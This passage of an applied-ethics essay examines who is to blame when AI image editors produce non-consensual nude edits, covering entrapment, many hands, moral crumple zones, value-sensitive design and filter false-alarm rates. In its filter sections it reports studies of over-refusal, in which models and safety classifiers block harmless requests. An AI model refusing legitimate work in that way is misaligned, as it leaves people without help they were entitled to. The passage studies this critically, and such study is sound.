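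### Temptation and entrapment

Philosophers have discussed tempting people into wrongdoing mostly in connection with undercover policing. Hill, McLeod and Tanyi (2022), in *Entrapment, temptation and virtue testing*, distinguish temptation, procurement and entrapment. An officer who walks unsteadily and drops some cash, hoping that a mugger will attack, is tempting him. An officer who asks a suspected dealer to sell him drugs goes further and procures the crime, meaning that he brings it about by requesting, recommending or urging it. Entrapment is procurement with a plan to prosecute or expose the person who gives in.

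The philosopher Paul Hughes argues that entrapment is wrong because temptation undermines the autonomy people need to be culpable. A tempted person's will, he writes, is "locked in an internal conflict". If he is right, a company whose feed tempts a man to make a fake nude of his colleague also reduces his blame. Hill and colleagues reply that tempting people does not in itself compel them, and that someone whose autonomy is merely reduced is still partly culpable. Their reply seems right. If inner conflict were enough to excuse people, a man who made the image despite qualms would be innocent, while a man who made the same image without qualms would be guilty.

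Hill and colleagues think procuring a wrong is worse than tempting someone to do it, because a person who asks for an act becomes "morally allied" with it. The person asked can fairly complain, "but you asked/advised/told me to do it!" An image editor might have a plain edit button, a feed of undressed celebrities, or a message under each woman's photograph that reads "See her without the dress". The message is the worst of these because the company is recommending the abuse. A user who acts on the message can fairly complain about the company, but his complaint doesn't show that he was unable to ignore it, just as a burglar is still guilty of a break-in that a friend talked him into.

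Such a company wouldn't be entrapping its users, since it wants customers and has no plan to expose them. Yaffe (2005) gives a reason to doubt that inducement by a business removes guilt. He argues that people entrapped by private parties still meet a necessary condition for deserving legal punishment, while people entrapped by the government do not. The government aims to make its target break the law, whereas private parties almost always want an act that happens to be illegal. A company that profits from undressing edits wants the sales and would presumably prefer the edits to be legal.

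A tempting design might also wrong the user. *Against Jeffrey Howard on Entrapment* discusses Howard's claim that we have a duty not to foreseeably make it more likely that another person will act wrongly, and that breaching this duty wrongs the person we induce. The article accepts a more basic obligation to respect people's moral capacities but denies that this obligation supports Howard's duty. Howard's duty looks too broad, since a company would breach it by translating its menus into Spanish. Even if Howard is right, a user can have a justified grievance against a company and still be fully to blame for what he did to someone else.

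Temptation reduces blame when it makes self-control unusually difficult. Suppose a man who has made such pictures before decides to stop and turns off all sexual suggestions, but keeps receiving them. If he finally gives in, he is closer to Jill, because the app made his good intention hard to keep. Being young can also reduce blame. Isserow distinguishes excuses from exemptions, which cover people who lack the capacities for responsibility, such as young children. A boy of 13 who follows an advertisement for a "nudify" app has more of those capacities than a small child but fewer than an adult, so he deserves some blame, though less than a grown man would. In both cases the company deserves more blame if it knew whom it was tempting.

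### Many hands

A fake nude usually depends on more people than the designer and the user. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described a "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to say who is accountable when it does harm. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) recounts one of her examples, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. A software error made the screen show that no dose had been delivered, so technicians gave another. Because several programmers and executives had helped to produce the machine, it was harder to see the responsibility of the most important ones.

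For an image editor, each party typically knows and controls something different:

| Party | What it may know | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Whether its collection includes sexual pictures taken without permission | What it collects and sells |
| Developer | What the model produces in tests | Training, and how it releases the model |
| Deployer | What customers request and complain about | Instructions, filters and buttons |
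| Distributor, such as an app store | How the app advertises itself | Whether to offer the app |
| User | Who is in the photograph and whether she agreed | Whether to make the request |

The fixed-sum picture exaggerates this problem. It implies that if a hundred people shared the blame equally, each would deserve only 1% of it. On the additive picture, the number of contributors doesn't reduce anyone's blame. Suppose the developer assumes that the deployer will add a filter, while the deployer assumes that the model already refuses to undress people. If neither checks, both are careless, and neither can use the other's carelessness as an excuse.

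People who deserve blame can escape it because outsiders may be unable to find out who knew what. It is also possible that no company did anything wrong. A developer might test its model's refusals competently, and a deployer might reasonably rely on the results, yet a rare interaction between the model and the deployer's instructions could disable the refusals. If a man then uses the editor to undress his colleague, he may be the only person to blame. But he is no more to blame than if the companies had been careless, because he doesn't inherit the blame they would have deserved.

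### Moral crumple zones

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over the system. Blaming the person protects the system's reputation.

One of her examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct gauge for the water in part of the system, wrongly concluded that too much was flowing, and shut off the backup pumps. Managers had also ignored persistent trouble with the plant's filters. Newspapers nevertheless blamed the accident on "human error" by the operators.

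Another example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's system was driving. A safety driver sat at the wheel, but research on automation had long shown that people are bad at taking over suddenly after passively monitoring a system. Within days, Tempe's police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and that the driver might face charges.

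Elish argues that people can put too much blame on whoever is nearest to the failure, but that person may still be partly at fault. Uber's safety driver was apparently looking down before the crash, so she and the company may both have been careless.

A man who deliberately uses an image model to undress a colleague is not in a moral crumple zone, because he controlled the decision that made the picture abusive. The idea applies better to an honest user who asks the model to remove a lamp post from a photo and gets back a picture of an undressed woman. If the company first responds by accusing him of evading its safeguards, he is taking the blame for its product. An employee can be in the same position. When xAI blamed one employee for Grok's "white genocide" answers, it did not explain why one person could change the instructions without anyone stopping the change.

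Elish describes people taking the blame for machines. Pitt worried about the opposite, that talk of values in artefacts would let people blame the machine. Heyndels answers that nothing in his view allows people to pass their responsibility to "some kind of non-human agency". He traces an artefact's values back to people, so finding a bad value is a reason to look for whoever put it there. He allows that we might one day create beings who belong to the moral community themselves, but his argument doesn't depend on that. His reply is a good answer to the philosophical worry, but the public might still blame the machine, and psychologists can test whether it does.

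### Whom people blame in experiments

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, studied how restricting people's options affects their sense of responsibility. They had 274 participants oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. In each one, the screen listed six actions, and the participant had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. A simulated AI system left six, four, two or one of the actions selectable, depending on the participant's group. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how responsible they, the AI system and its developer were.

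Participants with a single option felt less responsible than those in any other group. They also felt they had known less and contributed less to the crash. The groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly from one another, so the effect apparently depended on whether participants had any choice at all.

Ratings of the developer did not differ significantly between the groups. If participants had thought of responsibility as a fixed sum to divide between themselves and the developer, they should have rated the developer as more responsible when they rated themselves as less so. The result for the AI system is less clear, because the paper's summary reports no change but its results section reports a significant difference between people with one option and people with six. Some participants may therefore have shifted responsibility between themselves and the machine.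 Participants were trying to prevent a simulated crash, so the experiment is weak evidence of how abusers see themselves.

Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer "pseudo-choices", which make overseers look responsible without giving them any real control. An image editor could do something similar by asking users to tick a box that says "I have this person's permission". A user who ticks it falsely commits a further wrong by lying. But if the company never checks the answers and knows that many are false, the box does little to protect the person in the image and doesn't make the company less responsible.

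People also hold some AI systems responsible. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) had 975 Americans each rate half of a set of 26 entities, 14 of them AI systems. One measure, moral agency, combined answers to how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person and how far it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. Among the AI systems, a Roomba vacuum cleaner scored lowest and a Tesla with Full Self-Driving scored highest, at about the level of a chimpanzee but below a corporation or an adult human. Ladak and colleagues worry that such perceptions could deflect responsibility from developers. Their study doesn't show that this happens, because they didn't ask whether people who blamed the car blamed Tesla any less.

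These ratings do not establish who deserves blame. According to most philosophical accounts, moral responsibility requires capacities that current machines are not thought to have. If those accounts are right, people who blame a car are mistaken, even if most people would agree with them. Their judgements still matter in practice, because the same people serve on juries and decide which companies to trust.

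Klenk discusses an argument by Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues that someone who writes with the help of AI is open to blame if the text is bad but doesn't deserve matching praise if it is good. The argument is philosophical, not experimental, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* notes that philosophers disagree about whether praise and blame require the same capacities. Still, the argument fits the image editor well. A man who restores an old family portrait with one tap deserves little credit for skill, because the software did nearly all the work. The software does just as much if he undresses his colleague with one tap, but he is still to blame because he chose to do it to her. Although weeks of work could make the abuse worse by showing a more determined wish to hurt her, the lack of effort doesn't excuse him.

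## Value-sensitive design and the costs of making misuse harder

Designers deserve blame for added misuse only if they had a reasonable alternative, so they need a way to look for alternatives before a product goes on sale. One method is value-sensitive design, in which designers identify the people a technology will affect, find out what matters to them, and turn the answers into requirements that engineers can implement and test. Batya Friedman, a researcher in human–computer interaction, and her colleagues have been developing it since the 1980s. Its advocates usually reject the neutrality thesis, but Pitt could use the method too, since a filter can protect people whether or not it embodies a value.

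### Three kinds of investigation

Friedman, Kahn and Borning's *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* divides value-sensitive design into conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. In a conceptual investigation, designers work out whom the product will affect, which values are at stake and what those values mean. In an empirical one, they study people, for instance through interviews or experiments. In a technical one, they examine how existing products help or hinder a value, or build something that supports it better. Designers go back and forth between the three as they learn more.

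An early project concerned cookies, the small files that let a website recognise a returning visitor. The researchers first defined informed consent as requiring that people receive accurate information about likely benefits and harms, understand it, be competent to decide, act voluntarily, and have a clear chance to accept or decline. They then examined two web browsers and found that in 1999, as in 1995, both accepted every cookie by default without telling the user. So they redesigned a third browser to list cookies in a sidebar as websites set them. While testing it, they added another criterion, minimal distraction, because people who face constant requests for consent may start answering without thinking.

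The method also distinguishes direct stakeholders, who use a system or its output, from indirect stakeholders, who are everyone else it affects. In another project, a large screen gave workers in windowless offices a live view of a public plaza. The workers were direct stakeholders, and the people filmed as they crossed the plaza were indirect stakeholders. The researchers surveyed 750 of these passers-by and interviewed 30. More women than men worried about their privacy, whether one person or millions would see them. Had the researchers studied only the office workers, they could have reported on the workers' health and creativity without learning of these privacy concerns.

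### From consent to a measured misuse rate

The woman whose colleague uploads her photograph is an indirect stakeholder in the image editor, even if she has never used it. A company that asks only its customers what they want could easily overlook her. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), for example, asked chatbot users to choose, from thirteen values such as privacy and accountability, up to five that mattered most in the instructions companies give their chatbots. A similar survey would suit the editor's users, but it would leave out the people in their photographs.

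Consent is the value most obviously at stake for her. She may have agreed to appear on her employer's website, but not in a sexual version of the picture. Nobody has told her about the altered picture, so the first condition for informed consent is missing.

"Respect consent" is too vague for an engineer to build. In *Design for values*, van de Poel (2024) recommends translating each value into norms, which state what it requires in a particular setting, and then translating the norms into design requirements. Here the norm might be that nobody should make or publish a sexual picture of a real person who has not agreed to it. Several requirements could serve that norm:

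| Candidate requirement | How it helps her | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to undress people in photographs | The editor doesn't make the picture | It also refuses people who have agreed |
| Ask the user to confirm that she has agreed | An impulsive user may stop | A determined user lies |
| Keep pictures private unless the user publishes them | Fewer people see an abusive picture | The user still has it and can share it |
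| Keep a log of requests | The company can find and suspend abusers | The log holds private requests and photographs |

Designers can also work upwards from an existing feature by asking what it is for. With a default that posts every edited picture publicly, they might find that it serves the company's wish for attention and does nothing for the person pictured.

The company then needs a test that its design could fail, such as a maximum rate of misuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it aims for no more than 10 abusive pictures per 100,000 edits. Before it adds safeguards, reviewers check a random sample of 100,000 edits and find 80 sexual pictures of people who apparently had not agreed. After the company introduces refusals, they find 6 in a new sample of the same size. Because 6 is a small count, the true average could plausibly be from about 2 to 13 per 100,000, so the editor has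 probably met the target but might have narrowly missed it. A randomised trial would give better evidence of what caused the fall, but it would leave women unprotected from users in the control group. The company could avoid this by giving each group a different safeguard and comparing the results.

Klenk's advice to measure which actions a design makes likely, and then judge them, also gives the company another way to find stakeholders nobody thought of. The reviewers might notice that 300 of the 100,000 edits changed the total on a receipt, which would make employers who reimburse expenses indirect stakeholders too. The company would still have to judge which of those edits to welcome and which to prevent, because some users may have been restoring a faded number and others inflating a claim.

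### Whose values count?

Critics say that value-sensitive design gives designers no way to decide whose values matter. Friedman and her colleagues define values broadly as what people consider important in life, including morning tea and friendship. The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits objected that asking stakeholders for their values can't separate "genuine moral values from mere preferences, wishes and whims" (quoted in *Design Patterns for the Common Good*, 2025). *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* lists related complaints that practitioners hide their own influence on the result and can't justify the trade-offs they make.

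The definition of a stakeholder is just as broad. Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026) argue in *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* that it would admit clear bad actors to the design process, such as the owners of for-profit prisons. The man who wants to use the image editor to undress his colleague would also be a direct stakeholder, and he wants the company to remove the filter. Ajmani and colleagues object that the concept gives researchers no justification for excluding such people, though they don't accuse researchers of inviting them.

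Friedman and her colleagues have a partial answer. In a project to simulate city growth, the team committed from the start to fairness, accountability and democracy. It then let stakeholders who disagreed about issues like business expansion and open space compare plans by their own standards. The editor's company could likewise commit to consent and consider the man's views on speed and price, but not on whether his colleague's agreement matters.

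Someone still has to choose which values are not open to negotiation. *Value-sensitive design and global digital health* suggests a simple ranking in which moral values override others, such as cost and user satisfaction. That settles a conflict between the woman's consent and the man's convenience, but not one between her consent and another user's freedom of expression. Manders-Huits wants designers to adopt an explicit ethical theory. Van de Poel would rather have people examine together whether there are good reasons for the values stakeholders express, because designers work among people who disagree about morality. The choice between these approaches hardly matters for undressing a colleague, which almost any plausible moral theory condemns, but it matters much more for a cruel, non-sexual caricature of a politician.

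### When values conflict

A company's values will conflict even if it has chosen them well. In van de Poel's example, a lighter car uses less fuel but has less room for safety features. He describes four ways to handle such conflicts, and each could be tried on the image editor.

Designers can handle a conflict between values by putting them on a common scale and choosing the design with the best total, but that would require putting a number on a woman's humiliation. They can also set a minimum for each value. A company with an image editor might accept only designs that allow at most 1 abusive picture per 10,000 edits and block at most 1 innocent request in 500. A third option is to restate what a value requires. If consent meant getting permission for every edit, nobody could brighten a group photograph without asking everyone in it. Requiring permission only for sexual or degrading edits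 removes most of the conflict.

The last approach is to invent a design that avoids the conflict. A social network could send the proposed picture to the woman's account and release it only if she approved. But the man could then harass her by sending one proposal after another, so the designers would have to go back and consider what she would want to receive.

When stakeholders disagree, designers sometimes look for features that almost everyone wants and avoid any that some people strongly oppose. Automatic public posting would probably fail that test. Negotiation is less reliable because, as van de Poel warns, powerful stakeholders may get a compromise that suits them and leaves others out. The woman in the photograph could be left out, since she doesn't belong to an organised group, doesn't pay for the editor and may not know that it exists.

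### Products for every purpose

The developer of a general-purpose model can't interview every kind of stakeholder, because the model can affect almost anyone, whereas an office screen overlooking a plaza affects a fairly definite group of people. The developer also can't write a value into the model as it would write a rule into ordinary software. According to *LLM Use for Mental Health* (2025), language models learn values from large datasets and represent them probabilistically. A refusal that works in testing may therefore fail when a user rephrases the request.

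The best reply is to apply value-sensitive design to features and products as well as to the model. The stakeholders in a feature that edits people in photographs, for example, are fairly easy to name, even though the stakeholders in everything the model can do have no clear boundary. A developer can examine the most serious uses before release, and each deployer can examine its own product. These reviews won't catch every problem, so van de Poel recommends continued monitoring after release.

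AI can also influence the designers. Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues (2026), in *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI*, asked 18 professional designers to invent an AI tool for other designers. Each chose one value from a list of ten, had 20 minutes to develop an idea with a system such as ChatGPT, and was then interviewed. One participant who chose creativity said, "I couldn't tell where my own values ended and ChatGPT's began". During early brainstorming, 13 of the 18 tended to accept suggestions too soon, partly because they sounded technically expert and seemed to fit the chosen value. One design meant to promote autonomy gave users no visible way to override the AI.

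Most participants chose efficiency, which Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues attribute partly to the AI tools that designers routinely use. This is possible, but the participants chose their value before the exercise began, and people with deadlines may prefer efficiency for other reasons. The study had no group working without AI, so it can't show that the tools made anyone's designs worse. The researchers also stress that they did not run a full value-sensitive design process, which would have required designers to consider several values and the people affected.

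The participants were better at noticing that something was wrong than at describing what success would look like. That suggests starting with harms the image editor must not cause, and listing the people affected before asking a chatbot for ideas. When they made themselves pause before accepting a suggestion, some participants also found problems they had missed at first.

### Value-sensitive design for show

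A company could hold workshops, publish a list of values and then release the product it had already planned. Van de Poel concedes that there are no good methods yet for checking whether a design embodies the values its makers intended. He also finds few good examples of designers applying such methods to several values from start to finish, with a systematic evaluation of the results. This makes it difficult to refute a company's claim that its product offers "consent by design".

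Even a sincere process gives power to those who run it. *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop* (Friedman, Harbers and colleagues, 2021) warns that researchers decide which stakeholders to hear, in what order and how. It also calls for a collection of both failed and successful projects, so that others can learn which methods work. *Ethics and Values in Design* discusses a proposal to give technical teams a "values advocate", who would discover values and deliberately build them into the product. An advocate could speak for the woman in the photograph, but would have little influence if managers were free to ignore the advice.

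Companies can abuse value-sensitive design, but that isn't a reason to abandon it, just as we don't abandon safety inspections because companies can fake them. A company could make its claims easier to check by publishing its target for limiting misuse before launch and letting outsiders measure the result. It should also publish how many innocent requests it blocks, because any company can reduce misuse to zero by refusing everything.

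### How many innocent requests does a filter stop?

A filter can classify 99% of requests correctly and still block more innocent requests than abusive ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people send an image editor 1,000,000 requests and that 1 in 1,000 is abusive. The filter blocks 95% of abusive requests and wrongly blocks 1% of innocent ones. It therefore blocks 950 of the 1,000 abusive requests and 9,990 of the 999,000 innocent ones, or between ten and eleven innocent requests for each abusive one.

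innocent requests stopped per abusive one = (innocent share × false-alarm rate) ÷ (abusive share × catch rate)

The result depends heavily on how common abuse is. In each row below, the filter catches 95% of abusive requests:

| Abusive requests | False-alarm rate | Abusive requests stopped | Innocent requests stopped | Innocent per abusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 1% | 19,000 | 9,800 | 0.5 |
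| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 10.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 1.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 105 |

A filter that works well on an app that many people misuse may be a nuisance on one that people mostly use for holiday photos.

Whether ten or eleven mistakes are too many depends on how much harm each one does. Most people would accept ten or eleven failed edits of holiday photos to prevent one fake nude, but they might not accept the same number of blocked medical questions to stop someone from getting information that is in any library.

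The company could also ask everyone behind the 10,940 flagged requests to confirm that the person pictured had agreed, instead of refusing the requests. The 9,990 innocent users would then lose only a few seconds. But if only 40% of the abusive users gave up when asked, the question would prevent 380 abusive pictures, while refusing would prevent 950. A company might therefore refuse the most clearly sexual edits and question users about the doubtful ones.

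The measured rate of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, depends greatly on which requests researchers test. XSTest, a 2023 test by Paul Röttger and colleagues, contains 250 safe prompts, many deliberately worded to sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program. Meta's Llama 2, now a very old model, flatly refused 38% of them. When Anthropic tried a new set of classifiers on a sample of real conversations in early 2025, refusals rose by only 0.38 percentage points.

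Anthropic reported that over 95% of early sessions with Fable 5, a more recent system, involved no switch to a weaker model. This puts a rough upper limit of 5% on the share of those sessions in which its classifiers wrongly intervened. The true share is probably lower, since some of the switches must have been justified. But the figure leaves out refusals by the model itself, and it covers all users together. A security researcher whose ordinary work resembles an attack could trigger the classifiers every day.

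### Who bears the mistakes

An overall false-alarm rate of 1% can hide a much higher rate for a small group of users. Suppose 20,000 of the innocent requests in the example involve swimwear or medical photographs, and these account for 8,000 of the 9,990 false alarms. The filter then blocks 40% of these requests but only about 0.2% of the other innocent ones. A swimwear shop or a patient recording her recovery from breast surgery would find the editor almost useless.

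Filters for abusive language can wrongly flag posts by members of minority groups. Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that systems trained on widely used collections of labelled posts were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. Filters can also flag affectionate insults between friends and slurs that people have reclaimed. When Twitter checked its prompts, human judges rated 95% of the flagged replies toxic by majority. The rate of false alarms could be higher than the remaining 5% if the judges couldn't tell from the text that two people were friends.

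A company should therefore measure false alarms separately for the groups most likely to suffer them, and ask those groups how mistakes affect them. They are also stakeholders, but a team thinking only about victims of abuse could overlook them. When an alarm is false, a prompt that still lets the writer send the reply does much less damage than a refusal, though people may still resent repeated prompts about how they speak.

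### Numbness and surveillance

Prompts become less useful as they become more common. The cookie researchers worried that a person who had approved many trivial requests would approve a serious one without thinking, and Twitter's users cancelled a smaller share of replies when they were prompted again. If the image editor asks about consent whenever someone crops a picture, its users will learn to click "yes" without reading the question. It would be better to ask only about edits that undress or degrade someone, even if this misses a few abusive requests.

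Checks also reduce users' privacy. A filter has to inspect the photograph and the typed request, and a log keeps both where employees, hackers or the police could read them later. How a company should respond depends partly on what it means by privacy. Van de Poel distinguishes keeping information secret, giving people control over it, and sharing it only in ways that suit the setting. A company concerned with secrecy would store as little as possible and delete it soon. A company that cared most about control would tell users about the log and let them decide what to share, but an abuser would opt out. The third idea fits better here, because it would let safety staff see a flagged request while keeping it from advertisers.

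Logging only the flagged requests would cut the log in the example from 1,000,000 entries to 10,940, but about 91% of those entries would still concern innocent people. The log would also contain photographs of the women it was meant to protect. Properly checking consent could be even more intrusive. To confirm that the woman in a photograph had agreed to the edit, the company would have to identify her, perhaps by comparing her face with an identity document, and could end up with a database of people who had never used its product. Refusing the edit requires much less information about her.

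### Is it paternalistic?

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices for that person's own good. People who dislike refusals often say the company is treating adults like children. This charge has some force when an adult asks a chatbot about a risky diet and the company withholds the answer to protect her from herself. It has much less force when a man asks for a fake nude of his colleague, because the refusal protects the colleague. In *On Liberty* (1859), the classic attack on paternalism, John Stuart Mill accepted that society could restrain people to prevent harm to others.

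The case is different if a woman uploads a photograph of herself and asks for a nude version. A company that refuses because she might regret it is being paternalistic. If it refuses because it can't tell her from a stranger using her photograph, it is acting to protect other women, which isn't paternalistic. She still loses something she was entitled to want, and that counts against the rule. The company could reduce this loss by giving her the option to verify that the face is hers, though she would give up some privacy.

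A company can also be condescending towards the people it claims to protect. If it blocked every picture of a woman in a swimsuit on the grounds that women need protecting, it would stop women from editing their own holiday photos. Before adopting such a rule, it should ask women whether they want it.
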